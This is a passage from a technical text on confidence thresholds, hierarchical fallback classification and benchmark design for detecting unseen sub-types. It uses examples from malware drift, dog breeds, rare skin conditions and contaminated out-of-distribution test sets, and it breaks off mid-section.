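New sub-types can keep appearing after a classifier is deployed. Malware classifiers have the longest record of this problem because malware writers keep changing their programs to escape detection. Security researchers call the resulting change in the data "concept drift". *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes earlier work that traced drift in Android malware to particular families.

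In *Transcending Transcend* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues trained a malware classifier on Android apps from 2014 and ran it on apps from the next four years without retraining. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. By this measure, the classifier was worse than random guessing within a year.

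The Transcendent system decides whether to reject an app by its "credibility", the share of calibration apps from the predicted class that fit that class no better than the new app does. If only 2% of known benign apps fit as badly, the credibility of "benign" is 2%. The calculation comes from conformal prediction, but Transcendent doesn't use that method's guarantee. It rejects apps with low credibility because a low value suggests that the guarantee's assumptions have failed.

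Barbero and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each class to maximize F1 on accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15% of the calibration apps. With the best version, F1 on accepted apps averaged 0.95 over the 48 months, compared with 0.48 when the system accepted everything. A threshold on the classifier's own probability raised F1 only from 0.46 to 0.53. But the share of apps rejected by the best version started near the planned level and rose each year. No threshold can detect a new family whose measured features are the same as those of benign apps.

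#### A harder test

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested Transcendent again, alongside ten other classifiers. Their main data were Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Analysts labelled 400 apps a month for retraining, and the system could reject about 400 a month. The researchers set each month's threshold at the level that would have produced 400 rejections a month over the previous six months, using the unlabelled scores from that period.

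Every classifier got worse over the 30 months, losing 0.8 to 1.6 points of F1 a month despite the retraining. Of the 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score, 13 also became worse at giving mistakes lower confidence than correct answers. None placed more than about a third of a month's mistakes among its 400 least confident answers.

For nine of the 16, rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps because it removed correct malware detections faster than it removed errors. This matters less if rejected apps stay blocked during the review. All four versions of Transcendent raised F1, by 0.06 to 0.07. The best raised it from 0.38 to 0.45, far below the earlier 0.95, although the data, the retraining and the way of setting thresholds were all different. The nine declines were on the newer apps, and F1 mostly held steady or rose on three older collections.

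Herzog and colleagues compared three ways of maintaining the threshold. The middle column shows how much the monthly number of rejections typically differed from 400, and the last column shows the average effect of rejection on F1.

| Threshold | Distance from 400 rejections (median) | Change in F1 on accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 257 | −2.3 points |
| Reset monthly from all earlier months | 205 | −3.4 points |
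| Reset monthly from the last six months | 148 | −4.8 points |

The number of new apps fell from 5,600 to 1,700 a month, so most classifiers with a fixed threshold rejected far fewer than 400. Resetting the threshold frequently kept the analysts' workload closer to the plan, but it also sent them more apps that the classifier had got right. Frequent resetting makes sense when the number of analysts is the main constraint. If errors are the main expense, an operator should set the threshold by cost and let the workload vary.

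Resetting the threshold can't fix a score that no longer separates inputs to accept from inputs to reject. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a system for screening activity at the edge of a network, reports an attack that the system's score barely distinguished from normal traffic (AUROC 0.56). Recalibrating with labels from the day before reduced the calibration error only from 0.553 to 0.526.

An operator can detect some of these changes without labels by monitoring the rejection rate. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.95 rejects 9.7% of pictures when there are 20 non-pets and 22% when there are 200. But a new breed that the classifier classifies as "cat" with high confidence doesn't change the rejection rate. To find those mistakes, someone also has to label a random sample of the accepted pictures. On average, a sample of 200 would contain about three errors when the stream has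 20 non-pets and about 15 when it has 200 non-pets.

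## Accepting an unseen sub-type as its broader class

When a classifier's labels form a single list, a confidence threshold only lets the system act on an answer or withhold it. If engineers arrange the labels in a tree, the system can instead give the most specific answer that passes the threshold. For example, a classifier whose list of dog breeds doesn't include the borzoi has no correct breed label for one, but with "dog" above the breeds in the tree, it can answer "dog" when no breed is probable enough.

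### Climbing the class tree

Suppose a network has five labels, of which beagle, basset and foxhound are dogs and Siamese and Persian are cats. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, give a simple procedure that works with any trained classifier:

1. Correct the softmax probabilities with temperature scaling.
2. Give each broader class the sum of the probabilities of the labels below it.
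3. Start at the most probable label and move up the tree until a class reaches the threshold.

Here are three invented pictures with a threshold of 0.8:

| Picture | Beagle | Basset | Foxhound | Siamese | Persian | Dog (sum) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzoi | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | "Dog" |
| Aeroplane | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| Wolf | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | "Dog" (wrong) |

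A threshold of 0.8 on the individual breeds would reject all three. Moving up the tree to the broader class gives a correct answer for the borzoi but also accepts the wolf, because the network splits most of the wolf's probability among dog breeds. No threshold on the summed probability can accept the borzoi and reject the wolf, since the wolf's sum is higher.

The top of the tree contains every label, so its probability is always 1 and the climb always ends. The system has to treat stopping at the top as a rejection. If the engineers labelled the top "animal" and acted on that answer, the system would accept the aeroplane as an animal.

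### When the sum proves nothing

Without the two cat breeds, every label in the list is a dog breed. Softmax makes the probabilities of the listed labels add up to one, so the summed probability of "dog" is 1 for the borzoi, the aeroplane and a picture of random noise, and contains no information about the picture. Even with the cats included, a sum of 0.90 only means that the picture looks more like the training dogs than the training cats.

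Adding up label probabilities favours broad classes with more labels. With forty dog breeds and five cat breeds, a completely uncertain prediction gives each breed a probability of 1/45. The dog breeds then total 89%, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts the picture as a dog. Outlier exposure trains a network to give every label equal probability on examples from outside its classes, so it could cause the system to accept aeroplanes as dogs. An engineer can avoid this by training for an equal split between the broad classes, with 1/80 for each dog breed and 1/10 for each cat breed. Another option is to reject pictures with a separate score, such as energy, before adding up the breed probabilities.

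### Trading specificity for accuracy

The idea of retreating to a broader answer is older than most of the networks in this field. In 2012, Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, asked how a classifier could be as specific as possible while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level. They gave each class $v$ a reward for the information in its name:

$$r_v = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of labels in the tree}}{\text{number of labels under } v}$$

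The system then returns the class with the highest value of $(r_v + \lambda)\,p_v$, where $p_v$ is the summed probability. Raising $\lambda$ favours broad, safe answers, and a search on validation data finds the value that gives the required accuracy. With $\lambda = 2$, the invented pictures score as follows:

| Answer | Reward | Score for the borzoi | Score for the aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
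| Beagle | 2.32 | 4.32 × 0.45 = 1.94 | 4.32 × 0.25 = 1.08 |
| Dog | 0.74 | 2.74 × 0.90 = 2.46 | 2.74 × 0.55 = 1.51 |
| Cat | 1.32 | 3.32 × 0.10 = 0.33 | 3.32 × 0.45 = 1.49 |
| Top of the tree | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 2 × 1 = 2.00 |

The borzoi again becomes "dog" and the aeroplane is rejected.

Deng and colleagues built a classifier for 1,000 ImageNet classes that was right only 41.5% of the time when it had to name a specific class. When they required 90% accuracy, it named a specific class for 28% of pictures, a broader class for 55%, and only the top of the class tree, which covers every class, for 17%. In a smaller experiment, they removed five classes from training, including German shepherds and ambulances. The classifier still found the correct broader class for a significant share of pictures from the removed classes.

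Goren and colleagues tested their climbing rule on 1,115 more recent ImageNet classifiers. One of them, a large vision transformer, was wrong 13% of the time when it always named a specific class. With a threshold of 0.77, the error rate fell to 4%, and the answers kept 80% of the information on a scale like Deng and colleagues'. On average across the classifiers, climbing reduced the area under the error-versus-information curve by 15% compared with rejecting uncertain pictures.

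Falling back to a broader class is also useful in the field. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) describes a system with five levels of labels and a confidence threshold of 0.6. Almost 6% of predictions at the second level fell below the threshold and would have had no valid answer without the fallback. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 increased accuracy but reduced the share of predictions that passed from 93–98% to 77–89%, depending on the level.

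Goren and colleagues can also choose a threshold to meet a target accuracy. With a target of 95%, they missed it by an average of 0.02 percentage points. Like conformal prediction, their guarantee requires new pictures to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, and they tested it on classes the networks had learned. The results show that climbing to a broader class helps with hard pictures of familiar breeds, but pictures of an unseen breed violate the exchangeability assumption.

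### Stopping too low in the tree

The system moves up to a broader class only if the network's confidence in the breed is below the threshold. If the network gives a borzoi a 95% score for "greyhound", that score passes the threshold and the system reports the wrong breed.

Failure to return the correct broader class appears to be common. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, compared methods on classes that had no specific label in training. They set each method's threshold so that its answers on familiar pictures were fairly specific. The climbing rule returned the correct broader class for only 6% of the new cars, 7% of the aircraft, 12% of the birds and 34% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist.

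How much a wrong breed label matters depends on how the operator uses it. If every dog goes into the same photo album, "greyhound" is as good as "dog", and the system can convert every breed to its broad class. The operator can then apply the threshold to the summed probability of all the dog breeds. But if the project is looking for new species, or different breeds lead to different actions, labelling an unseen breed as a known one is an error.

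#### A label for "some other dog"

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, add an extra label under each broad class, such as "new dog" or "new cat". These labels have no training pictures, so their leave-one-out method supplies some by temporarily removing familiar classes from the tree. When "beagle" is removed, the network learns to label beagles "new dog", and when all the dog classes are removed, it learns to label dogs "new animal".

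They also trained a separate small classifier at each branching point, which learned to give nearly equal probabilities to pictures from outside its branch. Feeding the outputs of these classifiers into the leave-one-out model gave their best results. The table shows the share of pictures from new classes that received exactly the right broader label, with accuracy on familiar classes held at 50%:

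| Method | ImageNet | Animals with Attributes 2 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues' method, adapted | 10.9% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 15.7% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Leave-one-out with branch classifiers | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.3% |

In one example, the adapted older method labelled an unseen American foxhound "beagle", while both newer methods found the right broader class. The ImageNet figures are low partly because the test used about 16,000 new classes and 396 possible broader ones, and counted an answer one level too broad as wrong.

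Adding a constant to the scores of all the "new" labels catches more new breeds but mislabels more familiar ones as new. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) criticizes many methods for depending on such a constant, because someone has to choose it.

#### Probabilities along a path

In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to output probabilities at each branching point in a class hierarchy and multiplied them along the path. If "dog" has probability 0.9 and "beagle" has probability 0.5 among dogs, the path to "beagle" has probability 0.45. Their system follows the path to the most probable label and stops just before the first class that misses its threshold.

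On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, this gave the correct broader class for 73% of pictures from held-out classes. Accuracy on familiar classes fell from about 83% to 74%, mostly because the system stopped one level too early.

The 73% is less encouraging for dog breeds than it seems, because only two of the 17 held-out classes were close relatives of familiar classes. The other 15 came from large branches that had been removed entirely. Path probability separated those 15 from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.95, but the AUROC for the two close relatives was only 0.79. When the system got a held-out picture wrong, its answer was usually too specific.

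#### One network for each level

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) argue in *ProHOC* that it is unclear how to set a threshold at every branching point so that it works for both familiar and new classes. Instead, they train a separate network for each level. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats should learn features that all dogs share, while the breed network learns details that a new breed may lack.

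Their method turns the breed network's doubt into a probability for "unknown dog". Let $q$ be the total probability it gives to the known dog breeds, and $H$ the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one. Then

$$P(\text{unknown dog} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{s}{s+q}, \qquad s = H + (1-q)$$

For the borzoi, $q$ is 0.90 and $H$ is 1.01 (using natural logarithms), so $s$ is 1.11 and the probability of an unknown breed is 55%. If the dog-or-cat network gives "dog" 95%, the overall probability of "unknown dog" is 52%, compared with 21% for "beagle". For a clear picture of a beagle, with 97% on "beagle" and 1% on each of two other dog breeds, the probability of an unknown breed is 11%.

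Wallin and colleagues then choose the answer with the smallest expected distance from the truth, counted in steps along the tree. They report better results on three collections than earlier methods. But a network that is confident in the wrong breed has low entropy, so the formula can't detect the mistake unless the breed network also puts probability outside the dogs.

#### Using pictures with only a broad label

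Some operators have pictures of borzois identified only as "dog". One way to train on them is to reward the network for the total probability it gives to all dog breeds. Mohammad and Younis point out that this doesn't discourage the network from calling a borzoi a greyhound, because the total is the same however the network divides it among the breeds. The known breeds end up with the probability because only they receive specific labels.

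Arbor adds a "dog, unknown type" class and a gate that sets this class's share of the total for "dog". If the total is 0.90 and the gate's output is 0.7, the unknown type gets 0.63 and the known breeds share 0.27. During training, the method allows for the possibility that a picture labelled only "dog" might show a beagle whose breed nobody recorded. It estimates how often this happens from the share of known breeds' pictures that have breed labels.

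When 90% of the familiar classes' labels were reduced to the broad class, Arbor gave the correct broader class to 85% of the new cars, 83% of the aircraft and 76% of the birds. On iNaturalist, it reached 68%, compared with 46% for the best alternative. These are large improvements, but the network had seen pictures of the new classes during training. The results therefore apply to an operator whose unsorted images already include the new sub-types, and much less to one who has no images of them.

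### Vision-language models

CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, produces features that suit this approach. In Goren and colleagues' comparison, CLIP pretraining improved hierarchical answers more than any other training method, but only with a new last layer trained on ImageNet. CLIP models with this layer did 45% better on average than those without it.

General chat models that accept pictures have had more difficulty. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) reports that open-source models struggled to classify pictures at several levels of a hierarchy and attributes this to the language-model component. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) improved the accuracy of whole paths, from the broadest label to the most specific, by adding two training terms that reward consistent answers. That method assumes a complete and balanced tree of labels, but a new breed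 is by definition missing from the tree.

*OODBench* (2026) argues against defining unfamiliar inputs as those from unseen categories, because these models train on web-scale data. If a model can already recognize a borzoi, adding "borzoi" to the operator's list may work better than any fallback.

### Rare skin conditions

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) applied a two-level tree to skin images, with diseases as the unseen sub-types. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six ordinary photographs. Twenty-six common conditions had at least 100 cases each. Another 199 conditions were too rare for the classifier to learn individually, but together they made up about a fifth of the cases. The classifier had to name the disease, so it needed to reject unseen ones.

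The rare conditions were split into three groups with no overlap: 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. The classifier therefore couldn't succeed on the test group by memorizing particular rare diseases.

#### The hierarchical outlier loss

An ordinary "none of the above" label would combine 68 very different diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues gave each its own label, even those with only one or two cases, and placed them all under a broader class, "outlier". The 26 common conditions went under "inlier". For a case with the correct label $y$, the training loss is

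$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(\text{group of } y \mid x)$$

where the probability of a group is the sum over its labels. When the classifier is in use, the sum over the 68 rare labels becomes the rejection score.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of an unseen disease 25% for eczema, 15% for other common conditions, and 60% spread over a dozen rare ones. Eczema has the highest single probability, but the outlier score, the sum over the rare diseases, is 60%. As with the borzoi that the sum identified as a dog, the picture doesn't have to match any one rare disease, as long as it looks more like the rare group as a whole than the common one.

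#### Results

The AUROC in this table measures how well each score separated the 1,192 common test cases from the 937 rare ones. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure, softmax probability | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra label for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
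| 68 extra labels, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 extra labels, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| 68 extra labels, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Most of the improvement over a single extra label came from giving the rare diseases separate labels. The group term added only 0.011 to the AUROC, about as much as the results varied between training runs. With too much weight on that term, the network learned mainly to separate common from rare diseases and became much worse at identifying the specific disease.

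Adding rare diseases to the training set also helped. AUROC rose from 0.731 with 17 rare diseases to 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with all 68. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the improvement could come from the variety of diseases, the number of cases, or both.

The best system combined five networks with two kinds of pretraining. It reached an AUROC of 0.830 and an accuracy of 76.3% on common conditions. For rare conditions that could cause death or permanent impairment if untreated, its AUROC was 0.892, based on only 64 cases. Its AUROC was also higher than a simpler ensemble's in every skin-type group, but the group with the darkest skin had only 28 common and 18 rare cases.

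#### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

To compare thresholds, Guha Roy and colleagues assigned these costs, which a dermatologist checked:

| Case | System names a common condition | System withholds its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare condition | 1 | 0 |

Applying the reasoning of Chow's rule to these costs shows how cautious the system should be. Let $u$ be the probability that the condition is rare, and $c$ the probability that the diagnosis is right if the condition is common. Giving the diagnosis has an expected cost of $1-(1-u)c$, and withholding it has an expected cost of $0.5(1-u)$. Withholding is cheaper when

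$$u > 1 - \frac{1}{c + 0.5}$$

If $c$ is the ensemble's average of 76.3%, the system should withhold its diagnosis whenever the chance of a rare condition exceeds about 21%. In the test, the threshold with the lowest total cost caught 92% of the rare cases.

A clinic shouldn't copy that threshold. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about a fifth of the whole collection. With fewer rare cases, more of the withheld answers would be correct diagnoses of common conditions, so the best threshold would be less strict. The penalty for missing a rare disease is also the same whether the disease is harmless or life-threatening. A clinic could correct this by setting a higher penalty for dangerous diseases, which would make the best threshold stricter.

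### Who chooses the tree

The dermatology tree groups diseases by how many cases the researchers had. That suits a system that only needs to decide when to call a doctor, but the label "outlier" doesn't help the doctor choose a treatment. A tree with groups such as infections and tumours could give the doctor a more useful broad answer, if the diseases in each group looked similar enough for a network to learn the group.

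Most image researchers take their class tree from WordNet, which groups things by meaning. Wallin and colleagues, like the BREEDS team, had to rearrange it to group things by appearance. In the version they started from, a laptop was nine steps from a computer keyboard, while analogue and digital clocks were both directly under "timepiece".

Some methods now use language models to build class hierarchies. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) used ChatGPT to suggest broader classes for datasets without a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, then checked and corrected its proposals. The second method also avoids broader classes with only one member where possible.

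Scientific classifications often break that last rule. Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, matched the 200 kinds of bird in the CUB collection to a standard checklist and found that 87 of their 124 genera contained only one kind. For those birds, the genus has the same probability as the species, so the system has to move up to the family before the sum can increase.

Summing sub-type probabilities can produce a confident wrong answer when an input looks like members of a different broad class. A classifier trained on sharks, tuna, cows and horses might give a picture of a dolphin 60% for "shark" and 30% for "tuna", which adds up to 90% for "fish". The tree is biologically correct, but the network has learned what fish look like from animals that resemble dolphins.

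The opposite problem occurs when similar-looking labels are in different branches. If an unseen wild cat gets 50% for "cat" and 45% for "big cat", neither label passes a threshold of 80%. A broader class called "feline" would get 95%, so the classifier could accept the animal as a feline. Such a class might also have helped with the unseen big cats that Su and colleagues' network mislabelled.

The tree can also be built from the network's own weights, which might address both problems. Linderman and colleagues found no clear advantage over two trees based on WordNet, with an AUROC for detecting held-out classes between 0.91 and 0.94 for all three. They didn't measure whether the broad answers were useful, and a group derived from the weights may have no name or purpose for the people using the classifier.

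It makes sense to choose the broad classes according to the actions the system supports. Wallin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that treats bicycles, mopeds and electric scooters alike, as slow-moving vehicles. If the car meets a unicycle, that broad class is enough to decide how to drive. The engineers would still need to test whether the network puts unfamiliar vehicles in that class, because adding the label to the class hierarchy doesn't teach the network to recognize them.

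## Building test sets with unseen sub-types

To test a rejection rule, researchers need pictures of sub-types that the classifier was not trained on, and they must decide whether the system should accept or reject each one. Researchers who build benchmarks (shared test sets for comparing methods) decide this differently, so accepting a picture can be correct in one benchmark and an error in another.

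CIFAR-100 gives a simple example. One of its 20 broad classes, "large carnivores", consists of bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. Suppose an engineer leaves leopards out of training. In a broad-class test, like the one Su and colleagues ran on this collection, the correct answer is "large carnivore" and the system should accept a leopard. In an open-set test, like Choi and colleagues' split of the 100 classes into two halves, the classifier has to name the animal. It has no label for leopards, so the system should reject them. The table shows two invented scores, each with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures:

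| Score | Leopards accepted | Wrong treatment, broad-class test | Wrong treatment, open-set test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 15% | 85% | 15% |

The two error rates in each row add up to 100%, because both tests use the same decisions and each decision that is right in one is wrong in the other. A method could do well on both tests only if its scores changed with the label list. That can happen to some extent, since training a network to name each animal gives it features that separate lions from leopards.

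Published tests conflict in the same way. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) tests a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose labels include "cat" and "dog", on ImageNet pictures of Siamese cats, Persian cats and golden retrievers, all of which the system should accept. In Ahmed and Courville's hound test, where the labels are breeds, the system should reject a left-out breed. The 2022 list of dogs also includes the African hunting dog, a separate species that is less closely related to poodles than wolves are. An operator whose system has to reject wolves would probably want it to reject African hunting dogs too. CIFAR-10 doesn't record breeds either, so we can't tell from its labels which of these animals were new to the classifier.

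In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) consider it ambiguous whether a cat is an outsider for a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles, because the classifier may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. Under the label rule, the system should still reject the cat because neither "dog" nor "vehicle" is correct.

### Outsiders from another collection

Yang, Zhou and Liu measured how well differences in style between image collections can identify images from outside the training collection. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they built a score from the average and spread of the first layer's activations, which reflect an image's style far more than its content. This score separated the digits from images of letters and clothing with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.96 for softmax confidence. A detector can therefore do almost perfectly on this test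 just by recognizing the style of the digit collection.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran several detection methods on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector that uses one should do no better than guessing. But the methods scored blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as more familiar. When the photographs of unseen classes came from the same source as the ordinary ones, the AUROC was about 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

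Trained networks have a similar weakness. In one example, a network correctly classified a zoomed-in photograph of an ostrich with 98% softmax confidence, still higher than for 95% of the outsiders. But zooming in lowered the photograph's ranking by ViM score from above 99% of the outsiders to above only 62%.

An engineer can avoid most differences in picture style by taking familiar and unseen sub-types from one collection, as BREEDS does. Checking for remaining differences with an untrained network or a first-layer score takes little compute. If either one separates the two groups, the pictures differ in style, and the test may be measuring that difference.

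### Known classes among the unknown pictures

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random pictures from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as outsiders for ImageNet classifiers. Many of the pictures contained an object from one of the classifier's own 1,000 classes:

| Collection of "unknown" pictures | Share containing a known class |
|---|---|
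| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these objects were in the picture by chance, such as oranges behind a flying fox. A vision transformer recognized the oranges with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but the benchmark counts this as a success because the model's confidence was low enough to reject the image.

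Other pictures were included as unknowns because the sub-type they show has a different name from its known class. One benchmark treats rainbow lorikeets as unknown although "lorikeet" is on the label list, and another does the same with king vultures and "vulture". The first benchmark penalizes a classifier for labeling a rainbow lorikeet "lorikeet", even though that is a correct generalization to a sub-type.

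This contamination limits the best possible result. If 57% of a supposedly unknown collection shows known classes, a perfect detector with the usual threshold accepts 95% of those pictures, and so appears to wrongly accept 54% of the collection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures of known classes from their Species sample, the share that a vision transformer accepted fell by 26 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33 with the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had also made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was.

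#### Two cleaner collections

Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and they inspected every picture themselves. They also recommend reporting results for each class separately, because the average hides large differences. Their best detector overall accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier mostly labelled as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it labelled as bagels. Fur seals and sea lions can be distinguished in the photographs, since a similar network with a longer label list labelled the fur seals "fur seal" 92% of the time.

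Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. They began with the full ImageNet collection and removed every class above or below a known class in the WordNet hierarchy. They also removed all living things, because WordNet's links between them are unreliable. For example, it doesn't record that cattle are herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing among the remaining classes and another 6 hours looking for mislabelled pictures.

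On this cleaner set, the advantage of newer scores over softmax confidence nearly disappeared. These are the differences in AUROC, in percentage points, averaged over 13 networks:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | +3.3 | +0.7 |
| ViM | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| ASH-B | +5.5 | −0.3 |

ASH-B discards most of a picture's features and sets the rest to a common value before computing the score. OpenImage-O was one of the least contaminated collections, so contamination is unlikely to explain the change. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from the same source as the familiar ones, so there are fewer differences in style to exploit.

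ImageNet-OOD can't be used to test how a classifier handles unseen sub-types such as the borzoi, a dog breed. It resolves the dispute over sub-types by excluding animals and every sub-type of a known class. An engineer who wants to test generalization has to add those sub-types back and label them as inputs to accept.

Contaminated collections are also still in use. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, includes SSB-hard alongside NINCO as the difficult unknown classes for ImageNet.

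### Changes in content and in style

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares defining an outsider to the sorites paradox, in which sand is removed from a heap one grain at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. The paper proposes measuring how much each picture differs from the training data, without deciding whether it is an outsider.

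The method measures content and style separately using CLIP features, which place a picture close to its written description. It learns from descriptions that differ only in the object or only in the style to rotate these features so that the first half reflects content and the second half reflects style. It then assigns each picture one of eight grades for content and one of eight for style, based on the distance to its tenth-nearest ImageNet picture in each half.

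Long and colleagues tested eight detection methods and report that, for most of them, AUROC was nearly 40% higher at the largest change in content than at the smallest. For softmax confidence, AUROC rose by about 5.6 points per grade of content change and fell by about 2 points per grade of style change. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about one point per grade of content change.

These photographs contained few extreme styles, so the researchers also generated pictures in styles such as papercut and stained glass. On the generated pictures, the Mahalanobis distance rose by 2.9 points per grade of style and 2.7 per grade of content. It was at least as likely to flag a picture for its style as for showing something new.

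The effects of changes in content and style are hard to separate in ordinary image collections. Of 11.6 million ImageNet pictures, 472,201 had the lowest grade for both content and style. Only 898 combined the largest change in content with the smallest change in style, and none had the reverse combination. A random sample of unfamiliar pictures will therefore usually differ in both content and style.

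Unseen sub-types are often at the low end of the content scale, where Long and colleagues place animal subspecies. Grading the pictures helps an engineer cover a range of distances, but the right treatment at each distance still depends on the label list. The quality of CLIP's features also limits the accuracy of the grades. The style half alone still identified the correct ImageNet class for 7% of pictures, compared with 67% for the content half and 0.1% for guessing.

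### Results that depend on the class left out

Test results can vary greatly depending on which class is left out. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined a common procedure for collections with ten classes. They removed each class in turn, fitted three anomaly scores to unlabelled pictures of the other nine, and checked whether the missing class scored as more unusual.

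On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases with scores based on raw pixels and in 50% with scores based on learned features. In those cases, images from the missing class tended to score as more normal than images from the nine classes used for fitting. Reversing the scores would fix these cases but make the others worse, and an operator can't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the figures were 3% and 23%.

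To predict the problem, Ascárate and colleagues look at the $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$ and calculate the share with a different label:

$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of $i$, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are labels. If the ten nearest neighbours of a cat are three cats, four dogs and three frogs, the share with a different label is 0.7. Measured on raw pixels, the average share was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. A high value means the classes overlap, so a class missing from training lies among the familiar ones.

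Their scores didn't use the labels, so these percentages don't carry over to a trained classifier. But an engineer can make the same calculation with the features of a cat-or-dog network. If nearly all the borzois' neighbours are dogs of other breeds, the network has a good basis for answering "dog" but little for detecting that the breed is new. If many of the neighbours are cats, the borzois are likely to cause errors.

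Which sub-type is left out matters for trained classifiers too. A benchmark that left out only dogs would have made Su and colleagues' network look almost perfect, even though it made errors on unseen big cats.

### Full-spectrum tests

A full-spectrum test adds covariate-shifted pictures, such as blurred photos or sketches of dogs, to the inputs the system should accept. Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced this kind of test because earlier benchmarks either left such pictures out or treated them as inputs to reject.

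AUROC fell sharply in every comparison in the table below. "Similar classes" are unknown classes that the benchmark's builders considered hard to distinguish from the known ones, and "all classes" is an average over five collections of pictures of unknown classes.

| Classifier and unknown classes | Score | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, similar classes (2022) | Softmax | 0.96 | 0.36 |
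| ImageNet, similar classes (2023) | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, similar classes (2023) | MOS | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, all classes (2026) | Energy | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, all classes (2026) | RAS | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet, all classes (2026) | ASH | about 0.9 | 0.76 |

In the digit test, the system had to accept photographs of house numbers and scanned postal digits as well as the handwritten digits it was trained on. The AUROC of 0.36 means the classifier was usually more confident about letters and clothing than about these digits. MOS, which sorts the labels into broader groups during training, had the smallest drop in performance of the methods in OpenOOD v1.5.

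The 2026 figures come from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026). Their method, RAS, sorts a picture's features by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank among familiar pictures, then computes the energy score. RAS did better than energy alone but worse than ASH, an older method. Results on individual test sets varied widely around the average. ASH reached 0.89 on iNaturalist plants, but no method they compared did better than 0.61 on SSB-hard, where contamination makes a high figure impossible.

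Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the influence of style from the score itself. Their score, SEM, subtracts an estimate of how typical the picture's style is from an estimate of how typical its features are:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_{\text{style}})$$

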